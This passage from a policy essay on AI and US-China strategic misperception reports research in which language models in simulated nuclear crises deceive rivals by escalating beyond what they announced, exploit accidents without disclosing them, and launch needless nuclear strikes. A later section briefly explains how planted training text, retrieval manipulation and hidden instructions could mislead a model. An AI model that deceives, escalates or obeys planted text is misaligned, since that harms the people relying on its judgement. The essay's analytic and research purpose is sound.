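Others attacked the essay for opposite reasons. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for a cold war and reported that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the plan would give China an advantage.

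### Chinese interests

China's commerce ministry cited Amodei's essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. The state-run *Global Times* then quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both observations are accurate, but neither shows what the American government intends.

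A ministry that has to respond to American export controls gains from evidence that the controls are hostile, because it justifies retaliation and spending on domestic chips. The roboticist Liu Shaoshan told *Global Times* that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". He was talking about Anthropic, but a Chinese company with that status could also expect money and protection.

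Other Chinese groups gain from a less alarming estimate. Huawei gains customers when buyers expect more American restrictions, but a developer that prefers Nvidia's chips, or wants to sell its models abroad, would do better if relations improved. Scholars who want safety rules would also benefit. In the summer of 2025 Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Some Chinese commentary is also fairly neutral. A paper from a centre at Fudan University on an Anthropic proposal to pause frontier development explained the company's evidence that AI was improving quickly, and noted the proposal's strict limits.

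Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American belief in a race takes hold. Chinese officials and companies that want more money for AI could then quote American sources to justify their requests, much as American companies have quoted Chinese plans.

It is hard to say how often this already happens. Researchers could follow American companies through hearing transcripts, public contracts, campaign spending and submissions to the government. Chinese companies and ministries leave far fewer public records of what they ask for in private, and a scholar quoted in *Global Times* may say something different in a closed meeting. The finding that Americans did most to build the race account may therefore partly reflect how much easier it was to find American records. The incentives described here are mostly inferred from what each group stands to gain.

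## How AI systems misread rivals

People's assumptions about a rival can pass unnoticed into an AI system's results, because people decide what the system counts or write the text it learns from. A government that turns to AI for a more even judgment may therefore not get one, even though the system doesn't stand to gain from a particular estimate as officials, companies and ministries do.

### A Soviet machine for predicting war

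*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released in 2015, describes an early attempt to assess a rival by computer. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model to measure how the Soviet Union stood against the United States. The model was part of a programme called RYAN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", in which spies also looked for signs that the West was about to strike.

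The KGB's database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen to reflect the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. American power always scored 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and comfortable at 70, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

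These scores measured capability, but the KGB used them to forecast intent. It assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority, and the calculation did not test that assumption. The Soviet score would have been 45 whether or not Washington was planning a war, and a weak Soviet economy made an American attack look more likely. The lessons of the Second World War were also a poor guide to nuclear deterrence. American analysts later simulated a surprise attack as Soviet planners might have imagined it, and found that the surviving Soviet forces could still deliver roughly 1,500 warheads. That was only a quarter of what Soviet war plans required, but few attackers would have accepted that much retaliation.

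The spies' work depended just as much on what the KGB told them to look for. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, an overview of East German files on RYAN, counts 292 signs of a coming attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes obvious military ones, such as nuclear submarines leaving port in a hurry, but many others could easily have had an innocent cause:

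| Sign of a coming attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute |
| A mass campaign for blood donations | A shortage in hospitals |
| Mass slaughter of livestock | Expensive animal feed |
| Closure of the largest museums | Repairs, which the KGB thought might be a pretext |

The list contained only signs that pointed towards an attack, so nothing on it could have lowered the estimate. Some of the signs were opposites. The KGB told its officers to watch for both faster maintenance and a halt to maintenance at missile launch pads, and for both large exercises and the cancellation of scheduled ones. If each of the 292 signs had a 5% chance of appearing in a peaceful month, the spies would have found an average of about 15 a month in peacetime, and their reports would have alarmed anyone who did not know that this was normal.

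The search could also produce its own evidence. The list of warning signs included closer surveillance of Soviet citizens and the expulsion of Soviet staff, which is how governments usually respond to spying. The FBI noticed that, from 1982, Soviet agents were collecting more information on American military plans. If it had watched them more closely in response, the agents could have reported this as another sign of war.

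Some KGB officers saw part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, by Markus Wolf (1984), the head of East German foreign intelligence, records a warning from Major General Shapkin of the KGB against being deceived by the number of signs. Shapkin wanted to keep only the steps essential to an attack. He added that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without most of the listed preparations. This reasoning was militarily sound, but it meant that a month with few signs offered little reassurance, much as empty searches in Iraq failed to reassure American analysts.

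Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered. In a study of its origins, the CIA (1997) concluded that the Soviet fear of attack was probably genuine. The National Security Archive, a research institute that spent 12 years trying to get the advisory board's report released, considers the report the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues from East German records that RYAN was still only a project in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. If so, Moscow could not have concluded from RYAN that the exercise was cover for an attack.

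Wolf's note supports Colom Piella on the timing. In August 1984, the KGB had only just created a RYAN division, and Shapkin was warning that computer projects could fail over basic software questions. This is hard to reconcile with the board's account of a working model that produced monthly reports for the Politburo, though the board admitted that it did not know how far the model influenced Soviet leaders. The list and the scoring were flawed whichever account is right. KGB officers were still compiling monthly reports of possible signs in April 1989, more than a year after the superpowers agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles.

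### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, work without a list like the KGB's. They can use speeches, reports and news to predict a rival's next move, but nobody has written down how much weight each kind of evidence receives.

Researchers began testing this with earlier generations of models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their responses depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. They also distinguished little between opponents of different character.

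In a longer test, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

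| | Average error in forecasts | Average lean | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

These figures are hard to interpret because Payne's scale is uneven. Every step from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100, while the nuclear options run from 125 to 1,000. A model that forecast limited sanctions (20) when its rival launched a ground offensive (70) would have been within 50 points. The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 tended to overestimate its rivals' restraint, while Gemini overestimated their aggression.

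GPT-5.2 also misread a deliberate tactic of Claude's. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made its announcements credible. Once it moved to nuclear options, it went further than it had announced in most cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its escalation. Payne calls this projection, an error that people also make. GPT-5.2 mostly kept to its announcements, and its analysis did not allow for a rival that deliberately broke its own.

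Claude and Gemini misread GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its rivals took this as a sign that they could push harder. They were right, since it lost all four of those games against other models. But it won six of the eight games that had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11, wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before a devastating nuclear strike.

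GPT-5.2's restraint while it still had turns left to recover was poor evidence of how it would behave on the last turn, when holding back meant certain defeat. A government that thinks a race to superintelligence is almost over faces something like a deadline, so its past restraint may be a poor guide too. But Payne did not vary the deadline separately, so his games cannot show how much it mattered on its own. The scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes, and in one of them Payne told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive.

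Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did about 7% of the time. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated in only a quarter of cases. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

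The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. In each turn, the state that acted more harshly gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Several scenarios also included warnings that players who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. A model that followed its instructions had little reason to concede. The result is still a warning to a government that might give an AI adviser similar instructions, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would advise a government that wanted peace. Payne also notes that 21 games are enough to show the main patterns, but not for strong statistical confidence in every finding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since, and these may behave differently.

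### Accidents that look like choices

Payne built one kind of misreading into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. The model that had the accident knew about it, but its rival saw only the harsher action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns.

Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling their rivals about accidents, but no model ever said plainly that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and Gemini reasoned similarly in another game. The rivals treated accidents as evidence of character. After one accident, Gemini concluded that Claude was willing to break international norms to avoid looking weak.

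Payne compares this suspicion to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. But suspicion was sometimes reasonable. In an invented example, accidents affect 10% of turns. If a rival deliberately goes beyond its announcements in 70% of the other turns, accidents cause only about 14% of its surprise escalations. If it does so in just 5% of the other turns, accidents cause 69%. A good analyst would therefore check how often the rival had kept its word before deciding whether a surprise was deliberate.

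Such accidents could have made a restrained player look reckless. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice without choosing it. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on the rival's capital and cities. A government would struggle to convince anyone that such an attack was an accident, since one that had attacked on purpose would say the same. Better models would not solve this problem on their own, because a rival's actions alone do not show whether it meant them.

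In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a peaceful state may not know that its rival has misread it. By contrast, the AI systems in Payne's games had information showing which of their moves were accidents and could have told their rivals.

### The name on a proposal

Models can also misjudge a rival when there is no crisis. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and the other for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Only the named supporter changed: the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Chupilkin first asked for a score alone, then repeated the test and asked the models to justify their scores.

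| | US-backed, score only | China-backed, score only | Gap, score only | Gap with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 80.5 | 66.6 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 72.0 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85.0 | 49.9 | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| **DeepSeek Chat** | 85.2 | 84.8 | 0.4 | 13.3 |

The Chinese model, DeepSeek, scored the two countries' proposals almost identically until it had to give reasons. Its score for the China-backed proposals then fell from 84.8 to 61.5, while its score for the American-backed ones fell only to 74.8. In their explanations, the models often described Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese support as a risk to data security or trust. People often ask AI systems to explain themselves as a safeguard, but here the request changed the scores and brought the four models closer together. An agency that consulted all four without asking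 for reasons would have seen them disagree sharply. If it had asked for reasons, all four would have scored the China-backed proposals 12 to 18 points below the American-backed ones, and the agency might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Part of the gap may be justified, because it matters who helps to run a system for reporting cyberattacks. Claude took off about 27 points for Chinese support of that proposal but only 8 for Chinese support of the customs platform. Gemini, however, took off 27.5 points even for customs. Chupilkin objects that a model may include such a judgement without being asked to, and without showing how much it counts. The experiment used only two proposals, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and supporter, so it can't show how large the effect would be in ordinary policy work.

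An analyst who uses an AI model to judge a rival's intentions risks counting the same suspicion twice. Suppose the analyst sees a 30% chance that China is racing, and China then makes a proposal that gives no evidence either way. A model that put the chance at 60% before reading the proposal would still put it at 60% afterward. If the analyst mistakes that figure for new evidence that is one and a half times as likely if China is racing as if it is showing restraint, the analyst's estimate rises from 30% to 39%, although nobody has learned anything. In experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, people thought less of an offer when it came from an adversary. A rival's conciliatory offer may now face the same bias twice, first in the model and then in the official who reads its assessment.

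### What models expect at the United Nations

Chupilkin showed that a name changed the score, but could not show which score was right. Choi, Choi and Jang (October 2026) tried to supply a correct answer from UN Security Council records in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. They tested four models on the Council's five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

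In one test, Choi and colleagues asked the four models which of two countries was less cooperative or responsible in each of eight areas of the council's work, then compared the answers with a ranking based on the countries' actual votes. All four models rated China worse than its votes implied in six of the eight areas. In a similar test on seven topics, such as terrorism and human rights, three of the models ranked China too low on every topic, and Qwen, a Chinese model, did so on six.

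The voting record is a debatable measure of cooperation, though. Choi and colleagues gave credit for votes in favour of resolutions that failed and subtracted more for votes against them, so a country can earn credit by supporting a rival bloc's failed proposal. A model that ranks China lower may be biased, or its ranking may reflect behaviour that votes don't capture.

Another test avoids this difficulty because it has a factual answer. The models had to predict how each country had voted on 66 resolutions that failed. Choi and colleagues added one point when a model predicted a vote in favour but the country had voted against, subtracted one for the reverse, and counted half a point for errors involving abstentions. GPT-4o-mini greatly overstated China's opposition, with a score of −30, while the other three models slightly overstated its support, with scores between 4 and 9. The more consistent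 error was overstating support from the United States, Britain and France, which every model did by between 13 and 25 points. An analyst in Washington who relied on such a model might underestimate how obstructive American policy looks from Beijing.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and a mid-sized version of Qwen3, all smaller or older than the ones Payne had tested eight months earlier. Chupilkin's GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also older than their counterparts in Payne's games. The two later studies therefore show what kinds of bias to look for, but cannot show how strong those biases are in the models governments could use at the end of 2026.

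### When many agencies share a model

An intelligence service that doubts its own judgement usually asks another service. In 1984 East Germany decided to bring its list of signs of nuclear attack into strict agreement with the KGB's. If both services had then reported an alarm, their agreement would have shown little except that they were using the same list.

Governments can make this mistake more easily with language models, since a few companies make the most capable ones and train them on much of the same text. Suppose three agencies each ask a model whether a rival is about to reach superintelligence, and each model is as accurate as the spies in the preventive attack example, whose alarms were right about 30% of the time. If three models raise an alarm independently, the chance that the rival is close is 96%. But if the agencies all use the same model with the same evidence, three alarms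 provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still 30%.

Different models may still share some of their errors. If a common cause decides all three answers half the time, and the answers are independent the rest of the time, the chance that three alarms are right is only about 41%. An official who assumed that the agencies were independent would put the chance at 96%, and might order an attack because of it.

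How much AI models share errors depends on the question. Choi and colleagues tested models from American, French and Chinese developers, and all of them ranked China lower than its votes implied. In Payne's games, however, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals and Gemini overestimated them, so an agency that consulted both would at least have seen them disagree. Using several models therefore helps with some questions but gives false reassurance on others, and an agency has to test where it helps.

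Two rival governments might also rely on the same model. Payne played each model against a copy of itself once. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear options by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than warning that they might use nuclear weapons. One game each is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that using the same model does not make rivals safe. It could lead both to escalate, each correctly expecting the other to do the same.

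### Text written to mislead

RYAN's designers wanted signs that an enemy would find hard to fake. Shapkin thought documents about a decision to attack would be better, and recommended using the list of signs only when spies could not get them. Documents are better evidence of intent than cars in a car park, but an enemy can forge them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quotes an FBI finding that American agencies had used double agents to pass on material about military programmes. Some of it could have suggested that the United States was preparing to strike first. Whatever its purpose, such material would have strengthened the fear that RYAN was set up to investigate.

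Language models give a rival more opportunities to plant misleading information, because they read far more text than any spy service could, and much of it comes from sources that anyone can add to. A rival could publish many misleading articles in the hope that developers would train the next model on them. It could also target systems that search for documents when they answer a question, and so influence a single assessment. It might even hide instructions in a document. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the evidence it has to judge as text, and can mistake one for the other.

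A flood of text misleads most when the analyst's AI system counts articles from one source as independent evidence. Suppose a state that is racing to develop AI hires writers to produce 20 reassuring articles about its programme, and each article is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a state that is holding back as from one that is racing. If the system counts all 20 separately, its estimate of the chance that the state is racing falls from 30% to 6%. If it counts them as one piece of evidence because one government ordered them all, the estimate falls only to 28%.

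The same method can make a peaceful state look dangerous. Chupilkin's experiment suggests an easy way to do this. Replacing the name of a proposal's supporter, without changing the proposal, lowered Gemini's average score by 35 points. Someone who wanted Washington to reject an offer could spread a false report that Beijing was behind it. A third country or a company that would gain from hostility between the two powers might have as much reason to do this as either government.

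Planted text is also hard to trace once it has influenced a model. Anyone who doubted RYAN's conclusions and had access to the KGB's list could read its 292 signs and ask how the White House would look if it were not planning an attack. But a language model's assumptions are spread across billions of numbers, so analysts usually have to look for them by experiment, as Chupilkin did when he changed one name to see whether the answer changed.

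## How AI systems could correct misreadings

An analyst can test a language model by asking it the same question a thousand times with one word changed. This is harder to do with a cabinet, whose members remember their first answer. People may therefore find an AI system's errors easier to detect than their own. AI systems can also do work that analysts have no time for, such as reading everything a rival publishes.

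### Reading more of what a rival writes

State A raced because it underestimated how likely a peaceful State B was to build data centres. Much of the evidence A needed to correct that estimate was probably public, because banks, hospitals and software companies invite tenders, advertise jobs and report their spending. An agency with a few dozen linguists can read only a sample of these documents, but a language model can translate and compare nearly all of them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) lists this among the attractions of language models for governments, but does not measure the benefit.

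Models can also search for an idea when sources don't use its usual name. A search for "recursive self-improvement" would miss the work at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax, but a model looking for any account of AI helping to build better AI could have found it.

A rival has far more reason to hide a military project than a hospital's order for computers, so an AI system that reads widely can more easily find an innocent explanation for one data centre than rule out a hostile purpose for another. Elbaum and Panter warn that models invent facts, leave things out and cannot tell when they lack important context. Omissions are the harder problem, because an analyst can check a doubtful quotation but may never notice a document that the model missed.

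### Forecasting events and judging aims

AI systems have improved quickly at predicting events. The forecasting website Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored 20 points per question below the professionals. A bot would fall that far behind if it gave a 41% chance to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, which is too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

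The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the median superforecaster on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

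The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, makes the same objection more forcefully, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. The Metaculus results avoid the problem because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Dominus (2026) raises a different doubt. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, and by August none of the 527 tested, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. No market could price a rival's aims in this way, because nobody could say when to pay out.

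Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, but nobody may ever find out what a rival intended. An agency can partly avoid this problem by asking for forecasts of the rival's actions instead. Suppose an AI system gives a 40% chance that Beijing will stop companies publishing their leading models within a year. If a racing government would do this with probability 0.7 and a government focused on spreading AI with probability 0.1, the forecast implies a 50% chance that China is racing. If the second probability is 0.3, because such a government might also worry about hackers, the same forecast implies only 25%. Even with an excellent forecast, the conclusion depends on how a peaceful government would behave, which State A misjudged.

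A state considering restraint most needs to know whether its rival would hold back if it did. This is a conditional question, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems much worse at such questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in November that AI systems probably still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

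Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. A new AI model might alarm both Washington and Beijing, leading Washington to tighten chip controls in the same year that Beijing pools its chips. A forecaster could correctly expect the two acts to occur together although neither caused the other. The institute is testing how well AI systems separate cause from correlation in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision, which they can't do with a real crisis.

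Forecasts of AI itself have been especially poor. According to Alexander, leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A government that expects slow progress may see no innocent reason for a rival to hurry, and mistake its haste for aggression.

### Changing the instructions

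Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could make a model less warlike. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which Elbaum and Panter scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They changed either the model's written instructions or its "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and played ten games with each version:

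| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to plan how to meet objectives without provoking unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to think through ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

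With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. The research summary had the least effect, although it included a warning that adversaries may find offensive capabilities threatening. Such reminders also had little effect on the people in Bell and Quek's experiments.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support that. They tested one model, chosen because its developers had given it little safety training, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to calm a crisis would do so whether its rival was frightened or, like Hitler, seeking conquest. The instructions made the model's advice milder but did not necessarily make its reading of the rival more accurate.

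Instructions can also have unintended effects. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country that alone had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, but in one scenario the country was about to win anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of those games. It launched in 93% when told to write out all its analysis in English, which sounds like a safeguard, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese with the prompt still in English. An agency would have to test each instruction on the model it uses.

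### Asking models from rival countries

An agency can give the same evidence to an American model and a Chinese one and look for the source of any disagreement. Suppose both start with a 30% chance that B is a racer, and after seeing its new data centres one arrives at 66% and the other at 39%. If an analyst asks each for its assumptions, the analyst may find that they agree on how likely a racer would be to build the centres, but that the first puts the probability that a peaceful B would build them at 0.2 and the second at 0.6. The analyst can then look for evidence on that probability.

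However, a model's stated assumptions may not be the ones that produced its answer. Chupilkin found that asking models for reasons changed the scores they gave, so an analyst should also vary the evidence and check whether the answers change as the stated assumptions imply.

Agreement among models from different countries can mislead an agency that consults only a few of them. In Touchent's scenario with an almost certain victory, the American model GPT-5.2, the French model Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every game with the English prompt. The other American models' launch rates ranged from 0% to 79%, so the developer's country predicted little about whether a model would launch. An agency that consulted only GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek would have found models from three countries in complete agreement.

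The models may agree because they trained on the same text. Touchent thinks all nine probably trained on Wikipedia, and a Chinese developer that trains on English websites also takes in what Americans write about China. If an American and a Chinese model both repeat the same American commentary, the second adds no evidence, as when several agencies share one model. An agency can check how far two models share errors by comparing their mistakes on questions whose answers it already knows.

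Consulting more models does not solve this. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question lower than the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Metaculus could identify the best ten from their results on other questions, but no agency has a record of which models have judged Beijing's aims correctly.

### Kreps's case for speed

In a volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty causes more dangerous miscalculation than capability does. She therefore considers the worst time to be the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises. The pre-AGI zone would be shorter if AGI arrived quickly and governments could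 follow one another's progress through published tests and computing power.

Kreps expects AGI itself to help after that, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might lead to escalation and how a rival might interpret them. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible, so governments and companies would run their own simulations with common rules for inputs and tests. Kreps thinks the uniformity that people often criticize in AI writing and art would be a virtue here, because rivals would start negotiations from similar forecasts.

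She accepts that shared systems could spread shared errors, especially if governments treated the results as neutral truth, and that occasional invented facts could add up to a bad decision. She proposes tests, hardware audits and agreed procedures for handling failures. She also sees a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind. She suggests that China might think secrecy useful for modelling crises or for deception. She answers that states can open up in small, verifiable steps.

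That answer is the weakest part of her case, because a race gives states reasons to hide their progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, notes that companies which once held models back for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He also doubts that visible signs such as data centres alone can show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. The openness Kreps assumes would therefore reveal capability more than intent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing that a rival is close behind can lead the leader to cut corners on safety.

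Kreps and Brundage also expected different timetables. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty and much to gain from shortening it. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so speeding up would now remove less uncertainty and leave even less time for safety work.

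### Whether officials would take the advice

An accurate AI system cannot correct a misreading if officials ignore it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

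Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young civilians from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues counted each group as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. They caution that some of these participants may simply have trusted their first answer, so the figure probably overstates distrust of AI.

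The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Trusting a tested system more makes sense for identifying aircraft, but nobody can test a system in the same way on a rival's secret aims. Officials might trust a system's judgment of those aims because it had done well on short-term forecasts. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that people accept more bad advice from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies, so a better forecaster may make its users less careful.

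More senior officers also seem cautious, at least in what they tell researchers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, showing them descriptions of AI systems with different features. They trusted AI in strategic discussions more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control, and was subject to international oversight. This contradicts the idea that soldiers defer blindly to machines, though officers answering a survey are not under the pressure that the crew of the *Vincennes* felt.

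Political leaders may know less about AI than these officers. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 survey of American national security professionals, 96% said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and some complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that AI could challenge leaders' assumptions in a crisis or make groupthink worse. The outcome depends partly on whether leaders accept AI assessments that contradict their views. If they accept only those that confirm their suspicions, they will become more confident but no more accurate.

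### When one side has the tools, and when both do

Suppose a tool existed that could tell a state how a peaceful rival would behave. In the data-centre example, its effect would depend on who had it:

| Who has the tool | A's belief that B is a racer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 66% | Both race |
| **Only B** | 66% | A races; B knows that A is probably just afraid, but can only try to reassure it |
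| **Only A** | 39% | A holds back, so B sees no acceleration to misread |
| **Both** | 39% | Both hold back, and B can foresee how its data centres will look to A |

An AI system that corrects misreadings does the most good when the state about to misread its rival has it. If state A is about to misread state B, which wants only security, B would gain more from A having the system than from being the only one to have it. A peaceful government that denies its rival the best AI may therefore make it harder for that rival to see that it is peaceful.

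A real tool would probably reveal capabilities as well as likely behaviour. If one state alone could tell how close its rival was to superintelligence, it could choose the best moment for a preventive attack. The rival would have reason to hide more, which would leave both states with worse evidence.

If both states had such tools, neither would have that advantage, but both might react faster. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems, or people who rely too heavily on them, respond to each other's moves before leaders understand them. Hotlines may be too slow to stop it. Accurate tools would not prevent every slower race, because if B really were racing, A's tool would make that clearer and A would race with good reason.

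## How a state can show that it is holding back

Although a peaceful State B cannot choose the tools its rival uses, it can choose what its rival sees. It can most easily announce that it is holding back, but a racer gains from looking peaceful and would make the same announcement. Suppose State A is 66% sure that B is a racer. If a restrainer would promise restraint with probability 0.95 and a racer with probability 0.9, the promise lowers A's estimate only to 65%.

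A promise is more credible when a government would suffer for breaking it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, note that a government may face punishment at home if it abandons a peaceful policy it has championed in public, and that joining an international institution can constrain it. Foreign analysts then have to judge whether the public or the institution really would punish the government, and they may misjudge that too.

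### A first step that a racer would not copy

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. The loss must be greater for a hostile state than for one that wants restraint, because an equal loss does not help to tell them apart. Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance relies on this difference. If a rival takes advantage of their restraint, a restrainer and a racer lose the same amount. But a racer that holds back also gives up its chance to get ahead alone, which is the outcome it most wants.

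The two-round game described earlier can show this if the size of the first round varies. A restrainer gets 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone, and a racer gets 2 and 3. Both get 1 if both sides race and 0 if they hold back alone. Suppose each side sees a one-in-three chance that the other is a restrainer, and that in the second round restrainers trust only a rival that held back in the first. The first-round payoffs are then multiplied by a number for how much is at stake in that round compared with the second. The expected totals are:

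| First-round stakes | Restrainer holds back first | Restrainer races first | Racer holds back first | Racer races first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 1.97 | 1.40 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
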